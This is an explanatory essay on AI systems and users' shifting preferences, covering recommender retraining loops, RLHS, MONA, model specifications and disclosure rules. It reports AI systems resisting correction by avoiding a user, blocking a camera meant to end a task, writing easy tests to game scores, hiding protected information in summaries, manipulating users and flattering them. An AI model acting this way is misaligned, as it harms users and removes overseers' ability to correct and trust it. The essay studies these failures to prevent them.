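| Scores the future with its current weights, and plans as if they will never change | Passes the user, gets the correct weights and collects diamonds |

A system that foresees updates avoids the user because a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, and stopping scores badly under its current weights. Everitt and colleagues call this design "TI-considering" and the one that ignores future updates "TI-ignoring". TI stands for time inconsistency, where a system's later choices go against its earlier plans.

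The design that ignores future updates still accepts them when they arrive, but it can't prepare for them. It might spend a long time pushing rocks into the goal, then have to remove them to make room for diamonds. It also has no reason to seek updates, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A designer may also make this choice unknowingly when picking a learning algorithm. The researchers suggest that Q-learning, a common algorithm, may naturally ignore updates, while some versions of a similar algorithm, SARSA, may take them into account.

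They show that a system that ignores updates has no incentive to influence its reward function if the reward depends only on the state of the world and the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the system's own actions. Code inside a robot can be private, but a person's preferences can't, because people act on them. The robot in the soup kitchen would therefore still have an incentive to influence which job the human likes.

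The grid also makes updating look safer than it is, because the user's tile always sets the right weights. Bob, however, might give an update after he has been influenced.

Another design in the same paper anticipates updates without resisting them. The AI predicts which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then maximises that function. This is close to natural-shifts reward. But the AI may ignore a real update that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy.

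### What replanning changes for Bob, Derek and the reader

Carroll and colleagues point out that if the system replans using the person's latest reward function, initial reward becomes very close to the design that ignores updates. They recalculated the best policies for their cases, letting the system replan at every step as if the interaction were just beginning. The table compares the results for people who started out unaffected, ambitious or trusting and have since changed. The results for natural-shifts reward assume a horizon of at least two steps.

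| Person's state now | Either objective, no replanning | Initial reward, replanned | Natural-shifts reward, replanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob believes the conspiracy theories | Nothing | Show conspiracies | Show conspiracies |
| Derek is an unhappy poet | Encourage | Nothing | Encourage |
| The reader is disillusioned | Clickbait | News | Clickbait |

Replanning helps Derek and the reader under initial reward, because the system now uses the evaluations of the people who dislike the results. But Derek's relief is short, because in this case his old ambition returns when the system leaves him alone. At the next update the system encourages him again, so he would alternate between wanting to be a poet and regretting it.

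The reader is in a similar cycle. With the made-up ratings used earlier, clickbait earns 15 points from a trusting reader, and the ordinary news that follows earns 3 from a disillusioned one. If that one news item restores the reader's trust, the cycle averages 9 points per step, while showing only ordinary news would average 10.

Under natural-shifts reward, replanning helps the two of them only if the horizon is a single step. With a longer horizon, the system also considers that Derek would want to be a poet again if it stopped encouraging him, so it keeps encouraging him.

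Replanning makes things worse for Bob. Suppose his friends convince him of the theories. A system that still used his original evaluation would leave him alone, but one that replans would adopt his new evaluation and keep him convinced.

Natural-shifts reward used to protect him from this. If the system stopped, Bob would lose interest after one step, so the best plan is to show him the content once and then leave him alone. But after showing it, the system makes a new plan from Bob's new state, and that plan also begins by showing the content once, so the system never stops.

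The same postponement affects other objectives. Under final reward, a system following the fixed plan stops encouraging Derek only at the last step. If the system instead replans with a horizon of two or more steps, the last step is always in the future, so it never stops encouraging him. Under real-time reward, the postponement helps, because the fixed plan shows clickbait only at the last step and a system that replans never shows it.

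### How often should the system update?

The longer the interval between updates, the longer the reward function can stay out of date. If Alice changes her mind at a random moment and the system asks her once a month, it will serve her old wishes for about two weeks on average and a month at most. Learning from old feedback adds to the delay. If the designer fits the reward function to the last six months of ratings, then three months after Alice changes her mind, only half of the data will reflect her new view.

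Asking for feedback more often doesn't help once the system has locked in a person's preferences. Each time the system asks influenced Bob whether he wants conspiracy theories, he says yes. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining a reward model, since the person may ask to stay as they are. A client whose therapy chatbot has encouraged their unhealthy thinking for months could also tell it to continue. The new answer is sincere and up to date, but the system helped produce it, so it isn't independent evidence that the system was right.

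Frequent updates can even make recovery less likely. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that Bob has a 10% chance of recovering at each step if the system leaves him alone, but can't recover while it shows him the content. Under natural-shifts reward, the best plan shows him the content for ten steps and then stops. The next table shows what happens if the system follows this plan until the next update and then makes a new one. (This calculation uses Bob's ratings but isn't from the paper.)

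| Steps between updates | Steps on which the system leaves Bob alone | Chance that he has recovered by the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0 | 0% |
| 12 | 2 | 19% |
| 20 | 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 20 | 88% |

If Bob has recovered by the time of an update, the new plan leaves him alone permanently. A longer interval between updates helps here only because it contains a break from the content. A designer could keep the interval short and schedule a break before asking for feedback. The user would lose some service during the break, and it won't help if the influence lasts longer than the break.

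### Repeated retraining can undo a short horizon

Regular retraining can also weaken a safeguard against long-term influence. To limit such influence, a designer might build a recommender that chooses one item at a time without planning ahead. But many of these systems choose the item with the best predicted long-term result. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube's 2016 recommender picked videos this way, using the watch time of the whole session. They describe the process as a loop:

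1. Train a model $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ to predict the long-term metric if the system recommends item $a$ to a user in situation $s$.
2. Deploy a system that always recommends the item with the highest prediction.
3. Record the results and continue training the model on them.
4. Return to step 2 with the new model.

This loop does the same thing as policy iteration, a standard method for solving an MDP. The predictions describe what happens when the latest version of the system makes all later choices. Choosing the item with the best predicted outcome produces a better version, and retraining updates the predictions to match that version. If the predictions are accurate enough, the loop converges to the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

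In Bob's case, two rounds are enough. Suppose a session lasts three steps, Bob starts out unaffected, and the model predicts his total rating for the rest of the session.

| Version of the system | Predicted total if it opens with conspiracy content | Predicted total if it opens by doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First: never shows the content | −190 | 30 |
| Second: shows it only to people who already believe it | 100 | 30 |

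If the first version opened with a conspiracy video, it would show Bob nothing afterward. He would give −100 for the video, −100 for being left alone while influenced, and 10 once he had recovered, for a total of −190. But in the first version's records, people who already believe the theories rate the content highly, so after retraining, the second version shows it to them. If the second version opened with a conspiracy video, it would follow with two more, and Bob's ratings would be −100, 100 and 100, for a total of 100. Because this total is higher, the next retraining produces a third version that shows Bob conspiracy theories from the first step, while he is still unaffected. The result is the same as with real-time reward over three steps, even though each version chose only one item at a time.

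The equivalence holds only if the metric covers more than the next step, because retraining doesn't lengthen the horizon of a system that predicts only the next click. The predictions must also be accurate for items the current version rarely recommends, which requires some variety in the data. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that real recommenders filter and reorder items to add diversity. They say nobody has studied how much these factors reduce the influence of such systems in practice. A regularly retrained recommender therefore doesn't necessarily manipulate its users, but a designer still can't establish its effective horizon by checking how many items it chooses at once.

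### Asking after the consequences

People can misjudge advice when they rate it before acting on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators what would probably happen next before they give feedback. A language model simulates the user's decision and its outcome, so nobody has to suffer the consequences of bad advice during training.

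The paper compares two estimates of how well things will turn out for the user. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $\theta$ their preferences, and $EU(s,z;\theta)$ the benefit they can expect if the world is in state $s$. The foresight and hindsight values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z;\theta)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[EU(s,z;\theta)\big]$$

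Here $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is the user's beliefs about the world, which the chatbot can distort, and $P$ is the simulator's estimate, which the designer can keep independent of the chatbot's answers. If a chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the first value rises, but the second still reflects the real product.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each case, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of three options, while the user had to ask about them. A larger language model served as both the evaluator and the simulator of outcomes. The baseline used the same training methods, but the evaluator gave feedback straight after the conversation.

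The researchers measured the benefit to the user separately from satisfaction. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing something that failed the user's requirement scored −1. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid, so paying $1,800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,500 would score 0.83.

In the shopping task, training the Llama-2-7B model on immediate feedback with PPO gave an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71, so users would have done better buying nothing. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and the benefit rose to 0.18. When the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, the benefit was still 0.12, which suggests that the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate.

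The team then tested two trained chatbots, built on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
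| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence that a later question can reduce false reassurance. Immediate ratings hardly differed between the two chatbots, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have missed the problem. But the participants were shopping for products that met requirements the researchers gave them, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance. The study tested whether people learned that a product was unsuitable, so it doesn't show whether months of advice would change what they wanted.

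The mathematics makes a similar assumption, since both formulas use the same $\theta$. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight over $N$ steps gives the difference in benefit between two policies to within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the possible error is about 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. For fixed preferences, later is therefore better. For changing ones, a longer wait also gives the system more time to change the person who will answer, which is the weakness of final reward.

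Simulation can partly avoid this problem. Bob would object to the content if he saw a simulation of his future before it affected him, but he will approve of it if the designer waits to ask until he has become a conspiracy theorist. Showing people the consequences in advance lets them judge with better information before those consequences change them. Simulation wouldn't help Derek, who already accepts that a poet's life might make him unhappy.

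The method also needs a simulator that covers the important consequences. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Predicting whether a television has the right resolution is much easier than predicting how a year of therapy will affect someone.

### One step at a time, with an overseer's forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach. They have the overseer judge each action before its consequences are known, and train the system to maximise only that step's score. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At step $i$ the system chooses

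$$\arg\max_a\ \big[r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\big]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. A system can still learn useful preparation, but only if the overseer expects it to be useful.

With a trusting reader, clickbait scores 5 points more than ordinary news at the first step. If the overseer predicts that clickbait will reduce later reward by more than 5 points, the system shows news. If the predicted loss is smaller, it still shows clickbait. MONA can therefore correct a known weakness of myopic reward if the overseer's forecast is good enough.

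The failure it targets is multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a series of actions that the designer wouldn't want. The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both the same feedback:

- In a programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. MONA's measured score was lower and its code was better.
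- In a loan task, the same model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer, while cash flow was right 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. MONA didn't, and scored roughly as well as possible without that information.
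- In a grid called Camera Dropbox, a system earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the task after the first box. With a long horizon, the system learned to block the camera and push in a second box. With MONA, it pushed in only one.

The researchers designed these simple tasks to make the cheating possible, and none involves a person whose preferences change. The programming task is still relevant because the system's first action helps determine how someone will evaluate its second. MONA removes the reward for setting up a favorable later evaluation, so it should also reduce the incentive to turn Bob into an easier judge.

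MONA doesn't remove the incentive to persuade the overseer now. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix sycophancy, where a chatbot gets a high score by telling people what they already believe, because a single response is enough. If the overseer is Bob, a system could also change him through a series of small steps, each of which he approves as the person he has become by then. MONA gives the system no reason to plan this, but doesn't rule it out. A separate overseer would avoid this problem, but would become a privileged judge whose values the designer has to defend.

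MONA also reduces performance when people wouldn't recognise the best plan as good. The researchers give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low forecast. The researchers propose MONA for future systems whose plans people can't safely evaluate, and don't recommend it for the systems that existed when they wrote the paper.

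### Should the overseer see the outcome?

Farquhar and colleagues argue against the hindsight method. In a variation on the loan task, they replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision. The system quickly relearned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, because the copy responded to that tone. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its results.

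This is a real risk for simulated hindsight too, because a chatbot could learn to exploit the simulated user. The shopping task is less exposed to it because the final score depends on whether the product meets the user's requirement, which the chatbot can't change by talking. In the loan task, the outcome itself rewarded the use of nationality. Hindsight therefore seems better when the outcome is easy to check and the person's preferences are stable, and forecasts seem better when the system could influence how people will judge the outcome.

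A later study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), reproduced the published contrast between MONA and ordinary PPO training in the grid task, the simplest of the three. It also began testing approval learned from data, because the original paper had left open how far approval can depend on outcomes before the protection disappears. At the extreme, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again. A company could move in that direction unintentionally by training its overseer's forecasts on the length of past sessions and retraining them after each deployment. That would recreate the loop that trained the recommender to show Bob conspiracy theories.

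## What does it achieve to disclose whose preferences a system serves?

A company can make any of the choices described so far without telling its users. Alice might use her assistant for a year without learning that the company trained it on how satisfied people feel at the end of a conversation. Disclosure lets Alice, and others acting for her, see which choice the company made and object to it, though it can't show which choice is right.

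### Four things to disclose

"We personalise the assistant to your preferences" tells Alice almost nothing, because it is equally true under initial, real-time and final reward. A useful disclosure answers four questions:

- Whose preferences count: the user's, those of the operator that offers the product, or those of the developer that trained the model?
- From what time do the preferences come?
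- What happens when the person's present and earlier wishes conflict?
- How can the person change the rule?

The second question applies both to the instructions the assistant follows and to the evaluations its designer trains it on, and the answers can differ. Suppose the assistant follows Alice's January instruction to refuse fast food, but the designer trains it on how satisfied users are in June. The training then rewards the assistant for whatever leaves her satisfied in June, which could include persuading her to cancel the instruction. A disclosure that mentioned only the instruction would mislead her.

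Answering the third question requires Klassen and colleagues' distinction between a change in preferences and a preference about how events unfold over time. Their example of the second kind is wanting dessert after the main course. Alice's instruction is also of this kind, since she expected to ask for fast food later and wanted the assistant to refuse. If her health has since recovered and she no longer cares about the diet, her preferences have changed. She might ask for a burger in either case, so whoever writes the disclosure should explain how the assistant distinguishes the two, or admit that it can't.

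### A disclosure for Alice's assistant

A short disclosure for Alice might read as follows. The details are invented.

> This assistant works for you. Restaurants and delivery companies can't pay to change its suggestions. Our safety rules, which you can read in Settings, come before your instructions. The assistant follows your latest request, except on meals, where it follows the instruction you gave on 5 January. We train it on ratings that users give a week after each order, and never on how much they order. If you ask for food you told it to refuse, it will decline and show you your instruction and the reason you gave. It won't try to change your mind about your diet. You can change the instruction in Settings. Stricter versions apply at once and looser ones after 24 hours. Every three months we will ask whether you want to keep it. You can also see each time the assistant used it, and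 ask a person to review a decision.

Each sentence commits the company to something Alice or an outsider could check. Alice can change her mind, but the 24-hour delay prevents her from doing so because of one evening's craving.

The sentence about training is probably the most informative, but it also reveals a weakness. A rating given a week after an order still reflects Alice's preferences at that time. If the assistant has eased her worries about her health by then, she will rate her burgers highly. The company would have described its training honestly, but the training would still reward the assistant for breaking the promise in item 3.

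### Published rules for chatbots

OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out the rules the company wants its models to follow. The October 2025 version gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and then guidelines that context alone can override.

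OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what people intend and value instead of following their words literally. The commentator thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and concluded that the order of authority is essentially the same as before.

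This order determines whose preferences count, but users may not be able to see how it applies to them. In the 2025 version, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, and OpenAI notes that users may not know such instructions exist. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow its transparency commitments but doesn't require them to. If a meal-delivery company built Alice's assistant on an OpenAI model, she could read the whole Spec and still not know what the company had told the assistant about food.

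Under the Spec, a later instruction also replaces an earlier one at the same level of authority. The 2026 version applies this rule to a case very close to Alice's. A user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. The model asks one question and orders the cake if the user confirms the exception, as Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes. If the user asks for cupcakes for their child's class, the model should order them without asking.

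Under this rule, the system reminds Alice of her earlier request and then follows her present preference. She had asked for a refusal but would get a question instead. thezvi calls the rule a valid option but argues that you should be able to "tie yourself to the mast" with an earlier rule that is at least considerably harder to undo.

The objection is a good one for food. Someone who asks for help with impulse purchases expects to say yes when asked to confirm, so a single confirmation question offers little protection. But a lock can also hold someone to an old instruction after their circumstances have changed. If Alice's diet had turned into an eating disorder, an assistant that enforced her January instruction would be harming her. A delay is a reasonable compromise where waiting does little harm, provided the person can bypass it in an emergency.

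Neither version of the rule would protect Alice from gradual influence, because both take effect only when she makes a request that conflicts with her instruction. Suppose the assistant spends months soothing her worries, until she sincerely cancels the instruction. The rule then has no conflict to resolve, and the assistant can order the burger without asking her anything.

Other parts of the Spec address this more directly. In the 2025 version, OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for manipulation. OpenAI also says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That rules out the crudest kind of engagement training. But someone has to judge which time is beneficial, and the answer can depend on when they ask. Influenced Bob, for example, would say that his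 evenings of conspiracy videos were well spent.

### How visible is the use of an old preference?

Alice can't learn from a general document which of her past remarks is affecting today's answer, so the assistant has to tell her when it uses one. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the new Spec in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Someone who wanted predictable hours when their children were small, but no longer does, can then say so before the old preference determines the result.

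According to thezvi's summary of the new pages on context, the Spec also tells the model to use what it knows about the user silently or naturally where possible. That is sensible for a restaurant's name, which nobody wants to repeat. But some preferences go out of date, and users can't correct an outdated assumption they never see. It would be better for the model to decide when to mention a preference based on its age and the importance of the decision than on how smoothly it fits into the answer.

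Memory limits create a similar problem. OpenAI explains in the 2025 version that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts it down, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts remain. An instruction that Alice gave in January could disappear this way, and the assistant would then act on her present wishes even though nobody had decided to favour them.

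Some of the Spec's rules limit how far a model may adapt to someone's changing views without being asked. Context can override a guideline on tone, but only an explicit instruction can override defaults such as objectivity, which OpenAI says "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". In one example, a user who has said they are a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should still give both sides' arguments. If Bob showed a growing interest in conspiracy theories, a chatbot that followed this rule would keep giving him balanced answers until he explicitly asked for something else. His request would also leave a record of when his wishes changed.

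The new Spec also covers wishes a person doesn't have yet but might form after thinking. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that the user could regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of their later view as a decision they have already made. This resembles consulting the user's ideal self, except that the model can use that self's predicted views only to raise questions, and the actual user decides.

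Anthropic publishes a comparable document for its model Claude, which it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version relies more on judgement and character than on ranked rules. Claude is meant to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This addresses the long term more explicitly than a rule that the latest instruction wins, but it is less predictable, so Alice couldn't tell from it whether she would get her burger.

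All these documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says that it doesn't fully describe the training. A reader can therefore learn which of two instructions a model should follow, but not whether its training rewarded approval given during a conversation, after it, or months later. For the incentives discussed here, that timing matters more than which instruction takes priority.

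### Documents that describe the reward

A different kind of document starts from what the system optimises. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed that designers write such a report before deployment, to help designers and regulators evaluate the system.

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues developed the idea into a document that designers revise while the system is in use. They argue that documenting a single model misses the effects of repeated updates, and that choosing what to optimise amounts to a political decision about who bears which risks.

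A Reward Report has six sections, and several of its questions bear on changing preferences:

| Section | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and the dates over which the reward function is active |
| Optimization intent | The planning horizon, the metrics in the reward, and known cases of reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Whose interests are involved, and how users can contest decisions |
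| Implementation | How the designers built and measured the reward, and how often they retrain the system |
| Evaluation | Tests before deployment, and any unexpected behaviour after it |
| System maintenance | When the designers will revisit the report, what would trigger an earlier review, and a log of changes |

Together, the answers could expose problems that no single answer would reveal. For example, the recommender with the longest predicted session as its target picks only one video at a time, so its planning horizon looks harmless on its own. A reader who also saw the metric and the retraining schedule could recognise the loop that gradually produces long-horizon behaviour.

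Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example report with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. The chatbot's users could flag biased or inappropriate replies, and the designers planned to use this feedback in later versions. Questions in the report include which metrics the designers use, how often they will retrain the model, which outputs would make them take it offline, and who could veto its public operation.

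None of the standard questions covers which of a user's successive preferences the reward represents. The dates in the first section don't show this, because they cover the period when the reward function is in use. A company could truthfully enter "January to December 2026" for a reward function it learned from ratings given in 2023. The closest question, about the system's effects on its environment, is "Which dynamics are left external to the system, as drift?" A careful designer might answer that users' preferences change and that the model ignores this. The report would be more useful if designers also stated when people gave the evaluations and whether the system could have influenced those people beforehand.

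The EU's Digital Services Act requires a more limited disclosure. Under Article 27, online platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

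The two articles cover part of what a user needs to know about how a feed works and how to change it, but neither requires a platform to state whether it serves the user's present or long-term wishes. A platform could list predicted watch time as its main parameter without mentioning that a user said last year that they wanted to watch less. The option without profiling doesn't serve that earlier wish either, because it doesn't use personal data, including stated goals, unless the platform lets the user enter those goals separately.

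### Why disclosure leaves the incentive in place

Suppose a recommender trained on real-time reward tells Bob, before showing him anything, that it scores each step by what he wants at the time and that it may change what he wants. The arithmetic below is illustrative. It is based on the ratings that Carroll and colleagues gave Bob and doesn't predict how real users behave.

Over ten steps, influencing Bob scores −100 once and 100 nine times, for a total of 800. Doing nothing scores 100. Suppose that a recommender that influences people loses Bob with probability $q$, because he reads the disclosure and leaves before it has shown him anything, and that his departure scores 0. Influence still earns more on average as long as

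$$800(1-q) > 100$$

which holds until $q$ exceeds 87.5%. A disclosure could drive away four out of five people like Bob and the best policy would still be to influence the rest.

A longer horizon raises the threshold. It is 70% over three steps and about 89.8% over a hundred, and it approaches 90% as the horizon grows. The threshold also depends on what people do when they object:

| Response to the disclosure | Influence pays until the share who respond exceeds |
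|---|---|
| Bob leaves before any influence, and leaving scores 0 | 87.5% |
| Bob leaves after the first conspiracy video, which has already scored −100 | 77.8% |
| Bob leaves before any influence, and the designer counts this as −600 | 50% |
| Bob stays but switches to a setting in which the system does nothing | No threshold below 100% |

The last row matters for laws that require an alternative setting. Each Bob who switches scores 100, the same as if the system had left everyone alone. The system loses nothing on him by influencing the others, and it gains 700 points on each person who doesn't switch. Such a setting is worth offering because it protects the people who choose it, but it gives the system no incentive to treat anyone else differently.

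The system's average score also rises if fewer people act on the disclosure. If the share who leave falls from 50% to 40%, the average rises from 400 to 480. A chatbot that explains its own disclosure to users could therefore learn to explain it reassuringly, even if nobody at the company intended this. The designer should not let the trained system control the wording or timing of the disclosure.

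Asking Bob to renew his consent later doesn't solve the problem either, because he may already have been influenced by the time he answers, as with repeated requests for feedback.

### Experiments on disclosure

The arithmetic depends on some people protecting themselves in response to a disclosure. An experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) suggests that disclosure can leave people worse off. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other participants who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

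Advisers in the second group exaggerated more when their incentive was disclosed. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than without the disclosure. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. They may also have expected the estimators to discount their advice and raised their figures to compensate.

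The first explanation depends on human feelings about fairness and may not apply to an AI system, but the second could apply to any system that learns from results. A recommender trained only on people who have read a warning will learn whatever works on them. Still, the experiment involved a single number that the estimators could easily adjust, and the same thing may not happen when a person can leave or choose another service.

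In a more recent test, labels on AI-written messages had little effect on persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. The messages were persuasive, and the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their views, although most people believed the labels.

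This is good evidence that knowing a message comes from an AI doesn't protect people from being persuaded by it. It is weaker evidence about the disclosures discussed here, because the label identified the author but not the objective. Unlike a disclosure such as "We trained this system to keep you watching," it gave readers no reason to think the message worked against them. The study also measured responses to one message, whereas the main concern with a feed or an assistant is its effect over months of use.

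### Who can use a disclosure?

The case for disclosure is stronger if people other than the individual user are expected to act on it. An outside auditor can compare a company's promises with its system's behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against published behaviour rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It also cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI linked the problem partly to changes meant to make better use of user feedback.

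In that episode, the rule didn't prevent training from pushing the model toward flattery, but because OpenAI had published it, nobody had to argue about whether the flattery was intended. One of OpenAI's stated reasons for having a Spec is that a public target helps people tell bugs from intended behavior. OpenAI has also released its own set of tests, which uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible.

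A short test can show whether a model asks its one question before ordering a lava cake, but not whether it spent the previous three months weakening the user's resolve. To test the promise in Alice's disclosure that the assistant won't try to change her mind, an auditor would need many long conversations, real or simulated, and a comparison group whose assistant never discusses food. If users' health worries faded much faster than in the comparison group, the company would need to explain why. If the company had disclosed its training signal, the auditor would know which kinds of influence to look for.

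Disclosure also gives people a way to contest a decision. The Reward Report template includes a question about what recourse users have, and Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a defined group of stakeholders could have the power to demand an audit. An audit could also start automatically when a metric crosses a safety threshold. For a recommender, one trigger might be a sharp rise in the number of users who say they regret their time on it. Auditors could then check a log of changes to see whether the rise followed a change to the reward.

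Disclosure also lets people choose settings before the system has had a chance to influence their choice. Alice could decide at sign-up how firmly the assistant should hold her to her diet, and Diana could say whether she wants a nudge when she is tired. These choices give a person's earlier self more power over their later self, so they should expire or come up for review. The review is more useful if the system has stored the person's reasons. Alice could then check whether "my doctor is worried about my blood pressure" is still true, even if she no longer remembers how worried she herself was.

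Few people will read such settings closely, and nobody can foresee every way an assistant might affect them. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) propose a duty that doesn't depend on the user's vigilance. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. Under the proposed procedure, the designer must understand the context, identify whose interests the system must serve, assess those interests, and then build the system to be loyal to them and suitably careful. Benthall and Shekman present this as a way to deal with users' incomplete consent to complex systems.

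A duty of this kind can change the incentive where disclosure alone doesn't. In Bob's case, influence gains 700 points over inaction. Suppose an auditor detects it with probability $d$ and the designer then subtracts a penalty of $L$ points from the system's score. Influence stops paying when $dL$ is greater than 700. If auditors detect one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed 7,000 points. If better disclosure lets them detect half, 1,400 is enough. (These figures are illustrative too, and they assume that the legal penalty actually reaches the system's training.)

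Under a duty of loyalty, the designer must still decide whether to serve the Alice who wanted to diet in January or the Alice who wants a burger tonight. A fiduciary could claim to be loyal either way. The law would at least make the company responsible for justifying its choice, and a disclosure written before the dispute would show whether the company had made that choice in advance or come up with it afterwards.

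## Which failures matter most in practice?

A company that has to justify whose preferences it serves can't avoid every failure, so it needs to know which one would do the most damage in its own product. That depends on:

- how often the failure occurs
- how much the affected person loses
- how hard the loss is to undo
- whether the person or the developer would notice

Noticing matters more than it may seem, because a failure goes on doing damage until someone spots it and puts it right. Suppose a failure affects a share $f$ of users and costs each of them $c$ points a day. If it takes $n$ days to notice and $u$ more days to undo, the average loss per user is

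$$f \times c \times (n+u)$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an assistant's outdated idea of people's tastes affects one user in 50 and causes a loss of 1 point a day for three days. The average loss per user is 0.06 points. If manipulation affects one user in 1,000 and causes a loss of 5 points a day for 200 days, the average loss is 1 point, about 17 times as much, even though manipulation is 20 times rarer. But if someone caught and reversed the manipulation after ten days, its average loss would be 0.05 points, slightly less than the loss from the outdated idea of people's tastes.

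A person's regret is an unreliable measure of what they have lost. Bob, for example, regrets nothing after he is influenced. Harms that an outsider can confirm, such as lost money or a broken relationship, are a more reliable measure, but counting only these would miss harms that leave no such evidence.

### Flattery changes how people judge themselves

A chatbot can change someone's view of their own conduct without being cunning. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people recall a conflict from their lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that took their side about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half got one that disapproved of what they had done. The table shows the difference the flattering chatbot made compared with the disapproving one, in points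 on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Effect of the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the chatbot again | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger, at 2.07 and 1.55 points. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

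This is strong evidence that a short conversation can shift someone's judgement, which in a DR-MDP is a change in $\theta$. It is weaker evidence about flattery in particular, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot and part of the gap may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. In practice, people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also answered soon after the conversation, so the results don't show how long the change lasts.

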